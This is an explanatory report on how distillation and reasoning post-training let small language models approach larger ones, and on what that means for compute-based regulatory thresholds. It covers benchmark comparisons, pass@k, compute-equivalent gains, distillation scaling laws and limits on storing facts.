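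The comparison with GPT-4o has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of a tuned small model with an untuned large one, because the students had learned to reason at length and GPT-4o had not. QwQ-32B-Preview is a fairer comparison, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored higher than it on AIME but lower on the other two tests. R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on AIME. Size still helped among reasoning models, though a student less than a twentieth of R1's size scored within about seven points of it.

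As a control, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps, without any examples from R1. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size, trained only on R1's outputs, took less compute to train and scored 25.6, 7.1 and 17.0 percentage points higher on the three tests.

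Earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had failed, with the models repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics worked, reaching 22.3% on AIME compared with 7.9% for the ordinary tuned version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

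### A thousand examples

Shortly afterwards, two groups found that 800,000 samples were far more than a good base model needs.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with solutions written by a Google reasoning model. These were selected from about 59,000 such examples for difficulty, variety and good formatting. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP at each H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. That is around a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3.

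The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with a trick for making it reason longer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. On GPQA the order was reversed: the trained model got 59.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and R1 71.5%. (Experts with PhDs in the relevant fields score about 70%.)

The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. The model can't have learned much mathematics from examples that were wrong almost half the time. The examples probably taught it a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again, which it applied to mathematics it had already learned. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

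In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. An earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5%. They argue that this result requires a base model that already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and has room to write out long solutions. That knowledge had recently become much more plentiful in pretraining data. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens of text of every kind, while Llama 3, according to Ye and colleagues, had 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone.

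The small numbers don't include the work of selecting the data. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, partly by running strong reasoning models, including R1, and discarding the problems those models solved too easily. Still, both results fit the account Gudibande and colleagues gave two years earlier, in which light training brings out what a model learned in pretraining. By 2025, models were learning a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

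### Students too small for their teachers

If that account is right, imitation should work badly on models that have less to bring out. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten student models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model learned from solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, which were long and exploratory in one version and short and direct in the other. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

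| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short solutions, and all five larger ones learned more from long solutions. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten went in the expected direction. The smallest students also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one.

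Li and colleagues suspect that small student models lack the background knowledge to learn from a strong teacher model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics had much less trouble learning from long solutions than a general model of the same size. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones also helped, bringing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

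DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well when trained on the kind of material that the students Li and colleagues tested couldn't use, probably in large part because it had about a hundred times as many samples. The limit they found therefore seems to apply to small models trained on little data, and later work on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters has gone well past it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

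Reinforcement learning raises test scores, but a higher score can come about in two ways. The model may solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it may solve more consistently the ones it used to get right now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

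$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | pass@1 (average) | pass@100 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks more than seven times better on a single attempt, but the untrained model does better when each gets a hundred attempts, because it still occasionally reaches B.

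Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

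A model could get an AIME problem right by guessing. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible.

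By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every value of k, so distillation had apparently given it abilities that the base model lacked.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the result for reinforcement learning, arguing that training can extend a model beyond its base when the problems follow a suitable curriculum. Yue and colleagues studied the methods of the time on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the outcome. Even if training only makes rare successes routine, that is most of what people want from a capable model, because someone who needs one correct answer can't use a model that is right once in 200 attempts unless they can recognize the right one.

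The dispute matters for compute thresholds because, if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, the compute spent on pretraining still limits what a model can do. Distillation loosens that limit by passing on abilities from a teacher model.

### Small models in 2026

Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter model from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* reports that, after training on 448,000 samples, the student scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and 68.4% on GPQA, a science test. Those scores beat some models with 32 billion parameters. The student trailed its teacher by 9.2 points in mathematics and 11.7 in science, based on the teacher's scores of 92.5% and 80.1% listed in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues,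 2026).

Yan and colleagues also found that the student was running out of capacity. When they doubled its training set from 50,000 to 100,000 of the teacher's more varied mathematics solutions, its AIME 2024 score stayed the same and its AIME 2025 score rose by only 2.8 points.

The most striking result came in June 2026 from VibeThinker-3B, a model by the Chinese company Sina Weibo. In 2025 the company's researchers had shown with VibeThinker-1.5B that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could sustain a coherent chain of reasoning. VibeThinker-3B is twice that size and is built on a small Alibaba model for programming. Its training method looks almost like a response to Yue and colleagues. The researchers first trained the model on many different solutions to each problem from stronger models, and kept the versions of the model that solved the most problems over repeated attempts rather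 than those with the best single-attempt scores. They then used reinforcement learning to make the correct solutions more likely, giving the most weight to problems the model was solving about half the time. Next they trained the model on its own correct solutions. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions more reliably.

The table compares it with two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

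| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| HMMT 2025 (university-run mathematics contest) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad-level mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.5 |
| OJBench (contest programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
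| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 93.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

All three models reason at length, so this comparison avoids the problem with GPT-4o. The model with 3 billion parameters matches DeepSeek V3.2 in competition mathematics. But GLM-5 leads in every row except the last, and it beats the small model by 10 points or more on OJBench and GPQA.

Parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in computation. DeepSeek V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the 6ND estimate should count only those. The small model's total computation is unclear. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the model's developers disclose neither the processor hours nor the separate effect of each training stage.

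### Leaked problems and small exams

A model can do well on a test because the problems, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Public competition problems spread quickly across the web, and the AIME 2024 problems were almost a year old when DeepSeek published its distilled models' scores.

Xu and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues both removed training samples that shared word sequences with the tests. This catches exact copies but can miss reworded problems. AIME 2026 was public at least two months before the VibeThinker-3B report came out. Contamination can also favor large models. Gudibande and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might have been trained on some of their test questions.

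Problems newer than the model are a better check. *SOD* (2026) explains that LiveCodeBench labels each problem with its release date, so testers can leave out those released before a model's training cutoff. The gains from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model also hold up on newer problems. The starting model came out in August 2024, before AIME 2025 existed. On that exam, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.1% and the ordinary tuned version scored 4.6%. Both scores are a few points lower than on AIME 2024, but the improvement is about the same size.

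Xu and colleagues ran their model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, weeks before they published. Each contest had four problems, and the model tried each problem four times. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6, and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Four of the small model's five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also scored 12 out of 16, so they may all have failed the same problem.

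Memorized answers can't explain that result. It still covers only 32 problems, all short puzzles of a familiar type.

AIME is just as short. Each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and for a model that gets 60% right, chance in which problems appear gives a standard error of about 9 points. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found no statistically significant difference on AIME between its 16-billion-parameter model and the best models it tested, with one exception, and attributes this partly to the small number of problems. Xu and colleagues averaged over 64 attempts per problem, which reduces the randomness within each problem but not the error from having so few problems. VibeThinker-3B's lead of 0.1 points over DeepSeek V3.2 is therefore no real evidence that it is better, and even a lead of three or four points would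 be weak evidence. The case for VibeThinker-3B rests on its good results across several mathematics and programming tests.

### Longer answers

Small reasoning models also write far more than the older models they beat. On a set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per answer, about a tenth as many as R1. Perhaps the distilled models are no more capable than the older ones and just use more computation on each question.

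DeepSeek tested GPT-4o with 64 attempts at each problem. Taking the most common answer raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, still less than half of the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score from one attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the model they had started from, and it never matched the version trained on 1,000 examples. Separate attempts don't build on one another, so a model that goes wrong at the same step each time gains little from repetition.

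Once a model has learned to reason, longer reasoning does help. Muennighoff and colleagues extended their model's reasoning by blocking the ending whenever it was about to finish and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added word it went back and found the third. The method raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, after which the gains leveled off and the model began to repeat itself.

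Longer answers are therefore part of how the training works, and the training makes the added length useful. Writing them takes extra computation, which isn't counted in a model's training total. Small models need less computation per token. At two operations per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model can write 23 tokens with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write one.

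Results with extra computation at run time also suggest where model size matters. In one setup, VibeThinker-3B attempts each question 32 times, lists five key claims from each attempt, and checks them. Each attempt's vote is weighted by the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim out of five cuts the vote to about a third. This raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1% and the GPQA score from 70.2% to 72.9%. The gains in points are nearly equal, but the method removed about half of the remaining errors in mathematics and only a tenth of those in science. Extra computation seems to correct slips in reasoning but helps much less when the model never learned the relevant fact.

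### Facts, unfamiliar problems and long tasks

Xu and colleagues offer a general explanation. They suggest that reasoning relies on a small set of reusable operations, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, which fit into a compact model. Storing knowledge takes many parameters because it consists of a huge number of separate facts.

The results fit, since every small model here compares less well with a large one on GPQA than in mathematics. But GPQA is an imperfect test of knowledge because its questions also require reasoning. Size also can't explain the whole gap. In Xu and colleagues' figures, Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, does better on GPQA, with 76.2%, but scores 48.7% on the olympiad-level mathematics test, where VibeThinker-3B scores 76.4%. At least part of VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science probably comes from its training,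 which started with a programming model and used mainly mathematics and code.

The gap in science has also narrowed. In January 2025, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored barely above chance on GPQA, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Eighteen months later, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 70% or more, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are still behind OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that scored 77.3% according to Muennighoff and colleagues, and further behind the large models of 2026.

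*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two reasons why a small reasoning model might fail even when it can reason at length. It may be bad at noticing that an approach isn't working, or it may need information that more reasoning can't supply. Better training might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a larger model or access to outside sources.

Performance on unfamiliar problems is harder to judge. The LeetCode contest problems were new, but they were of a type that the model had practiced heavily. Ye and colleagues report better evidence of transfer. Training on their 817 mathematics examples improved scores by an average of 40.5 percentage points across ten other tests, some of them outside mathematics. This suggests that the way of working carries over to other problems whose answers are easy to check, but how well it works on open-ended problems is largely unknown.

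The largest gap in the evidence is on long agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps and has to deal with the results of its own actions. DeepSeek tested its distilled models on mathematics, science questions and contest programming, and Xu and colleagues added instruction following. A small difference in reliability could matter a great deal in longer tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of its tasks, while one that does so 97% of the time finishes 22%. This exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often recover from mistakes.

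There is some reason to expect distilled models to struggle with agent tasks. Yan and colleagues found that distilled students drift from their teacher because in training they always continue from the teacher's text, but in use they continue from their own, so small deviations build up. They reduced the problem by letting the student begin a solution and having the teacher take over at a random point. Their work covered single answers to single questions, which are much shorter than most agent tasks.

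The table gives the state of the gap in each domain and the comparison behind each entry.

| Domain | Gap to the larger model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Closed with DeepSeek V3.2; narrowed with GLM-5 | Xu and colleagues: AIME 2026, 94.3 against 94.2 and 95.8; HMMT 2025, 89.3 against 90.2 and 97.9 |
| Short programming problems | Closed | Xu and colleagues: 123 of 128 new LeetCode submissions, against 122 for GPT-5.2 |
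| Harder contest programming | Left open | Xu and colleagues: OJBench, 38.6 against 48.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Following explicit instructions | Closed | Xu and colleagues: IFEval, 93.4 against 92.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Graduate-level science questions | Narrowed | Xu and colleagues: GPQA, 76.2 for Qwen3.5-4B against 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Factual recall, after broad imitation | Left open | Gudibande and colleagues: Natural Questions, 15 against 31 for ChatGPT |
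| Factual recall, after narrow imitation | Narrowed | Gudibande and colleagues: Natural Questions, 27 against 31 for ChatGPT |
| Long agent tasks | Left open, for lack of measurements | None of the studies above |

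## Scaling laws and estimates of how much compute tuning replaces

If tuning adds eight points on a mathematics test, someone setting a threshold in FLOP needs to know how much extra training compute would have added the same eight points. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated this for a range of techniques and called the result the compute-equivalent gain.

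### From a test score to an amount of compute

The calculation starts with a model's training compute, C, and its score on some test. Adding the technique raises the score. C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C, so a technique with a gain of 5 raises the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

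One of their examples involves verifiers, which are models that pick the best of many attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers had trained one verifier on whether each final answer was right and another on people's judgments of every step. The second raised the score by about 8 points. With the first verifier, a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 72% where the smaller model scored 52%, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then 8 points are worth

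$$\frac{C'}{C} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The result depends as much on how well extra training works as on how well the technique works. If the larger model had gained only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as $200^{8/10} \approx 69$ times the compute. A very high compute estimate can simply mean that more training barely helps on that test.

Davidson and colleagues could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, on school mathematics problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model used about 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier's gain had to be greater than 26.

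### Large gains at low cost

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running new experiments. The results covered tools, prompts, programs that organize a model's work into steps, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better tuning data. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many exceeded 20. The one-time setup typically took less than 1% of pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, although some techniques used far more compute for each answer.

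| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
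| Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Preference tuning (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 for following instructions, over 130 on three tests, none on many others | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 in the last row is based on judges' preferences, which the tuning was designed to win, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. On many tests of ability with checkable answers, the same tuning was worth no extra compute.

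They also got 3,900 by multiplying two gains, more than 30 for supervised training and more than 130 for RLHF. Gains often don't combine that way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured several improvements to language models separately and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9.

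The estimate for imitation is based on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that was trained on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. OpenAI hadn't disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took a midpoint of 10. Their figure for Orca leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

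The estimated gain can depend more on the choice of test than on the technique. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple scaling formula to the model tuned on scientific text, they got a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test and 5 on another. They considered some of these results implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that make their methods look good, and a technique can look better than it is when the larger model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. The gain is meaningless for tasks that a model can't do at all without tools. Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate and more on the overall pattern.

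Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the later shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which scored 48% and 77% on GPQA. Epoch AI thinks the added training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But OpenAI hasn't published the figures, and o1 may not have started from GPT-4o.

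This kind of tuning may not always use so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, far above the 1% typical of the older techniques. In 2025 it reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Under a law that adds up all training compute, tuning will count for more as its share rises.

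### What the student gets from the teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula for distillation to controlled experiments instead of comparing finished models. The students and teachers in these experiments had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Each student started from scratch and learned to match its teacher's probabilities for every next token, whereas DeepSeek's R1 students started from finished models and learned to copy written solutions.

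The formula predicts the student's pretraining loss, or prediction error:

$$L_S = L_T + G\,\big(A N_S^{-\alpha}+B D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\,\big(1+R^{1/f_1}\big)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad R = \frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. $N_S$ and $D_S$ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The factor G grows as the teacher's loss falls, and R is the teacher's loss relative to $\tilde{L}_S$. The remaining letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to 697 training runs.

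In the formula, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The shortfall is smaller when the student is larger or trains on more text, and larger when the teacher is much more capable than the student. The teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss.

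With the fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.37 for a student with 1 billion parameters after ordinary training on 20 billion tokens.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 |

A teacher harms the student if it is no better than the student could become on its own. Better teachers help, but with diminishing returns, and past a certain point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. For this student, that point is a teacher loss of about 1.7. The exact figure is an extrapolation, because probably no teacher in the experiments reached a loss that low, but Busbridge and colleagues did see the same reversal in their training runs.

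One explanation for why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student comes from a simplified mathematical model, in which a strong teacher devotes part of its capacity to patterns that the student can't represent. A student copying that teacher does worse on the patterns it could have learned. This may also be why the smallest Qwen students learned more mathematics from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion.

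Distillation lets a small model reach its best possible loss with less text, but it doesn't lower that loss. With unlimited text and an ideal teacher, the student ends up at the same loss as with ordinary training, because its size sets the limit.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Whether distillation saves compute depends on whose compute goes into the total. Using the same approximation as 6ND, the full cost is

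$$C \approx \underbrace{6N_SD_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_TD_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_TD_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

For a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion training tokens, one of the sizes Busbridge and colleagues used, the formula gives a loss of about 2.0. The student from the last table, trained with this teacher, would have a loss of 2.28. To reach the same loss by ordinary training, the student would need about 58 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

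| What the total includes | Distillation | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Also running the teacher | 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Also training the teacher | 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP |

Distillation needs about a third as much compute as training without a teacher if the teacher's compute is not counted. Including the compute used to run the teacher removes the saving. The two methods are nearly equal in the middle row, since a 1% error in the predicted loss, about the size of the formula's usual error, could move the 58 billion tokens to anywhere between 44 and 81 billion. When the total also includes training the teacher, distillation needs more than 20 times as much compute.

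Busbridge and colleagues found more generally that when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training does at least as well for the same total compute. Distillation does better when the teacher already exists, has another use (as a commercial product, for instance) or serves many students. In this example, a developer who saved the teacher's probabilities and reused them would break even after about 33 similar students.

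A compute total for the student alone would leave out more than 98% of the operations used to produce it. If the teacher was large enough, its developer may already have had duties under a compute threshold. But the next developer to use that teacher benefits from its training without repeating it.

### Why facts need more room than procedures

A teacher model can't give a student model more facts than the student can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this storage capacity by training models on invented biographies, because they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. After enough training, models of different sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

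In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a birthday had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes about 16 bits, or 8 parameters at 2 bits each. A model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 125 million birthdays if it stored nothing else. They estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Real models fall short of this. To store 2 bits per parameter, a model must be trained on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, it stores about 1 bit. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special label at the start of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Better data can therefore help a small model use more of its capacity, but it doesn't seem to raise the limit.

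Each new fact takes up more of a model's storage capacity, while a model can reuse one procedure on many problems, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. Distillation should therefore pass on procedures more easily than facts, especially obscure ones, which a small model doesn't have the capacity to store.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested this with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month as newer models came out, which could be due to chance. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as general benchmark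 scores.

Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, so some of the link between model size and accuracy comes from how the test was built. But this filtering doesn't easily explain why accuracy hardly rose over time.

The limit applies to facts stored in a model's parameters, but a model can also retrieve facts from outside text. In one study that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model with 172 million parameters and a searchable store of text predicted Wikipedia articles better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without one. On two other datasets, the store of text made almost no difference. A small model with a search engine can make up for missing facts when it can produce the right query and the answer is written down somewhere.

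Learning a procedure also depends on basic skills. A later paper in the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's work, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that a short post-training stage can't add these skills if pretraining left them out. Even adjusting every parameter fails unless it continues for about as long as pretraining did. When developers save reasoning examples for the later stages, the simplest two-step reasoning begins to appear only in models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The paper recommends mixing such examples into pretraining from early on. If that works, some apparent limits of small models result from how developers have trained them.

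### Methods that help large models more

A compute-equivalent gain is a single number, but a method's benefit can change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up figures for the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek V3.2 uses. The design might give the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

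On those figures, the larger run starts with 100,000 times the compute of the smaller one. After both developers adopt the method, both runs have more effective compute than before, but the larger run now has about 360,000 times as much as the smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that this happened with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated the transformer's advantage at a factor of about 350. Most other improvements they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2 and helped about equally at every scale. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better methods than developers with small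 ones.

Their largest models had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 depends on extending a trend far beyond that size. An earlier analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in how steeply performance improves with compute played a negligible part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the newer result. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. In that case, they could have found more methods that suit small models if they had looked.

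The measured gain from better methods also depends on whether it is measured before or after a company scales up. Suppose, again using Davidson's invented numbers, that a company raises its training compute from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP and also improves its methods. At the new scale, the old methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the result, a 3.3-fold gain. At the old scale, they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson is asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power, and thinks this distortion is small when companies measure every few months. The distortion is much larger when someone applies a gain measured in a frontier company's training run to a model trained with a thousandth of the compute.

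These results concern pretraining, but tuning shows some of the same tendency. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. Anthropic's preference tuning had lowered the test scores of small models and raised those of large models.

### From small experiments to large models

All of these formulas describe models well below the thresholds. The largest model in the distillation experiments has 12.6 billion parameters. By the 6ND estimate, training a model of that size at Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a five-hundredth of the European Union's threshold.

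The distillation formula also predicts loss, not test scores. Busbridge and colleagues used their student models' results on a range of tests to support loss as a stand-in for ability. But most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and on school mathematics problems, so the formula can't predict the kind of mathematical progress that R1's students made. Capacity per parameter is a better guide to which facts a model can store than to what it can do with them.

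### Catching up once or staying level

Suppose a large model has 100 times the training compute of a small one. If tuning improves the small model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the large model's lead in effective compute falls to 10 times. If the large model's developer then applies the same tuning and gets the same gain, the lead returns to 100 times. If the tuning gives the large model twice the gain, the lead rises to 200 times. In both cases, the small model has gained only on the untuned version of the large one, and the gap between the two has not narrowed permanently.

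The comparison that opened this subject was between a tuned small GPT-3 and an untuned large one, so it doesn't show how the two compare when both are tuned. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied the same supervised tuning to models with different amounts of pretraining in a controlled setting. The models came in ten sizes, were pretrained with up to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and were taught to solve puzzles. Tuning improved them, but among models of the same size, those with more pretraining did better both before and after it.

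Gains from some techniques can also run out. Davidson and colleagues suspect that taking the most common of many answers gives a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to combine them. Tool use and tuning data leave more room for improvement.

Distillation is a partial exception, because the most capable model has no stronger teacher. Its developer can't gain from distillation in the same way, so small models can keep the benefit and improve with each new generation of large ones. They stay close behind the large models but don't catch up, and only as long as someone keeps training better teachers and letting others learn from them.

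There is also a case for real convergence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a world in which better hardware and methods reach everyone, and low-budget models eventually catch up with the frontier. Under the scaling law fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute always has a loss about 26% higher. If the large model's loss is 1.00, the small one's is 1.26. After progress equivalent to a million-fold increase in compute for both, the losses are about 0.50 and 0.63, so the difference has halved from 0.26 to 0.13 even though the ratio is the same.

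*Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges that frontier companies may keep their best methods and data to themselves, which would slow convergence considerably, but argues that it still happens in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Whether a shrinking gap in loss also means a shrinking gap in abilities depends on the task. On a test with a maximum score, the gap in abilities has to close eventually, but on open-ended work a small difference in loss could still matter.

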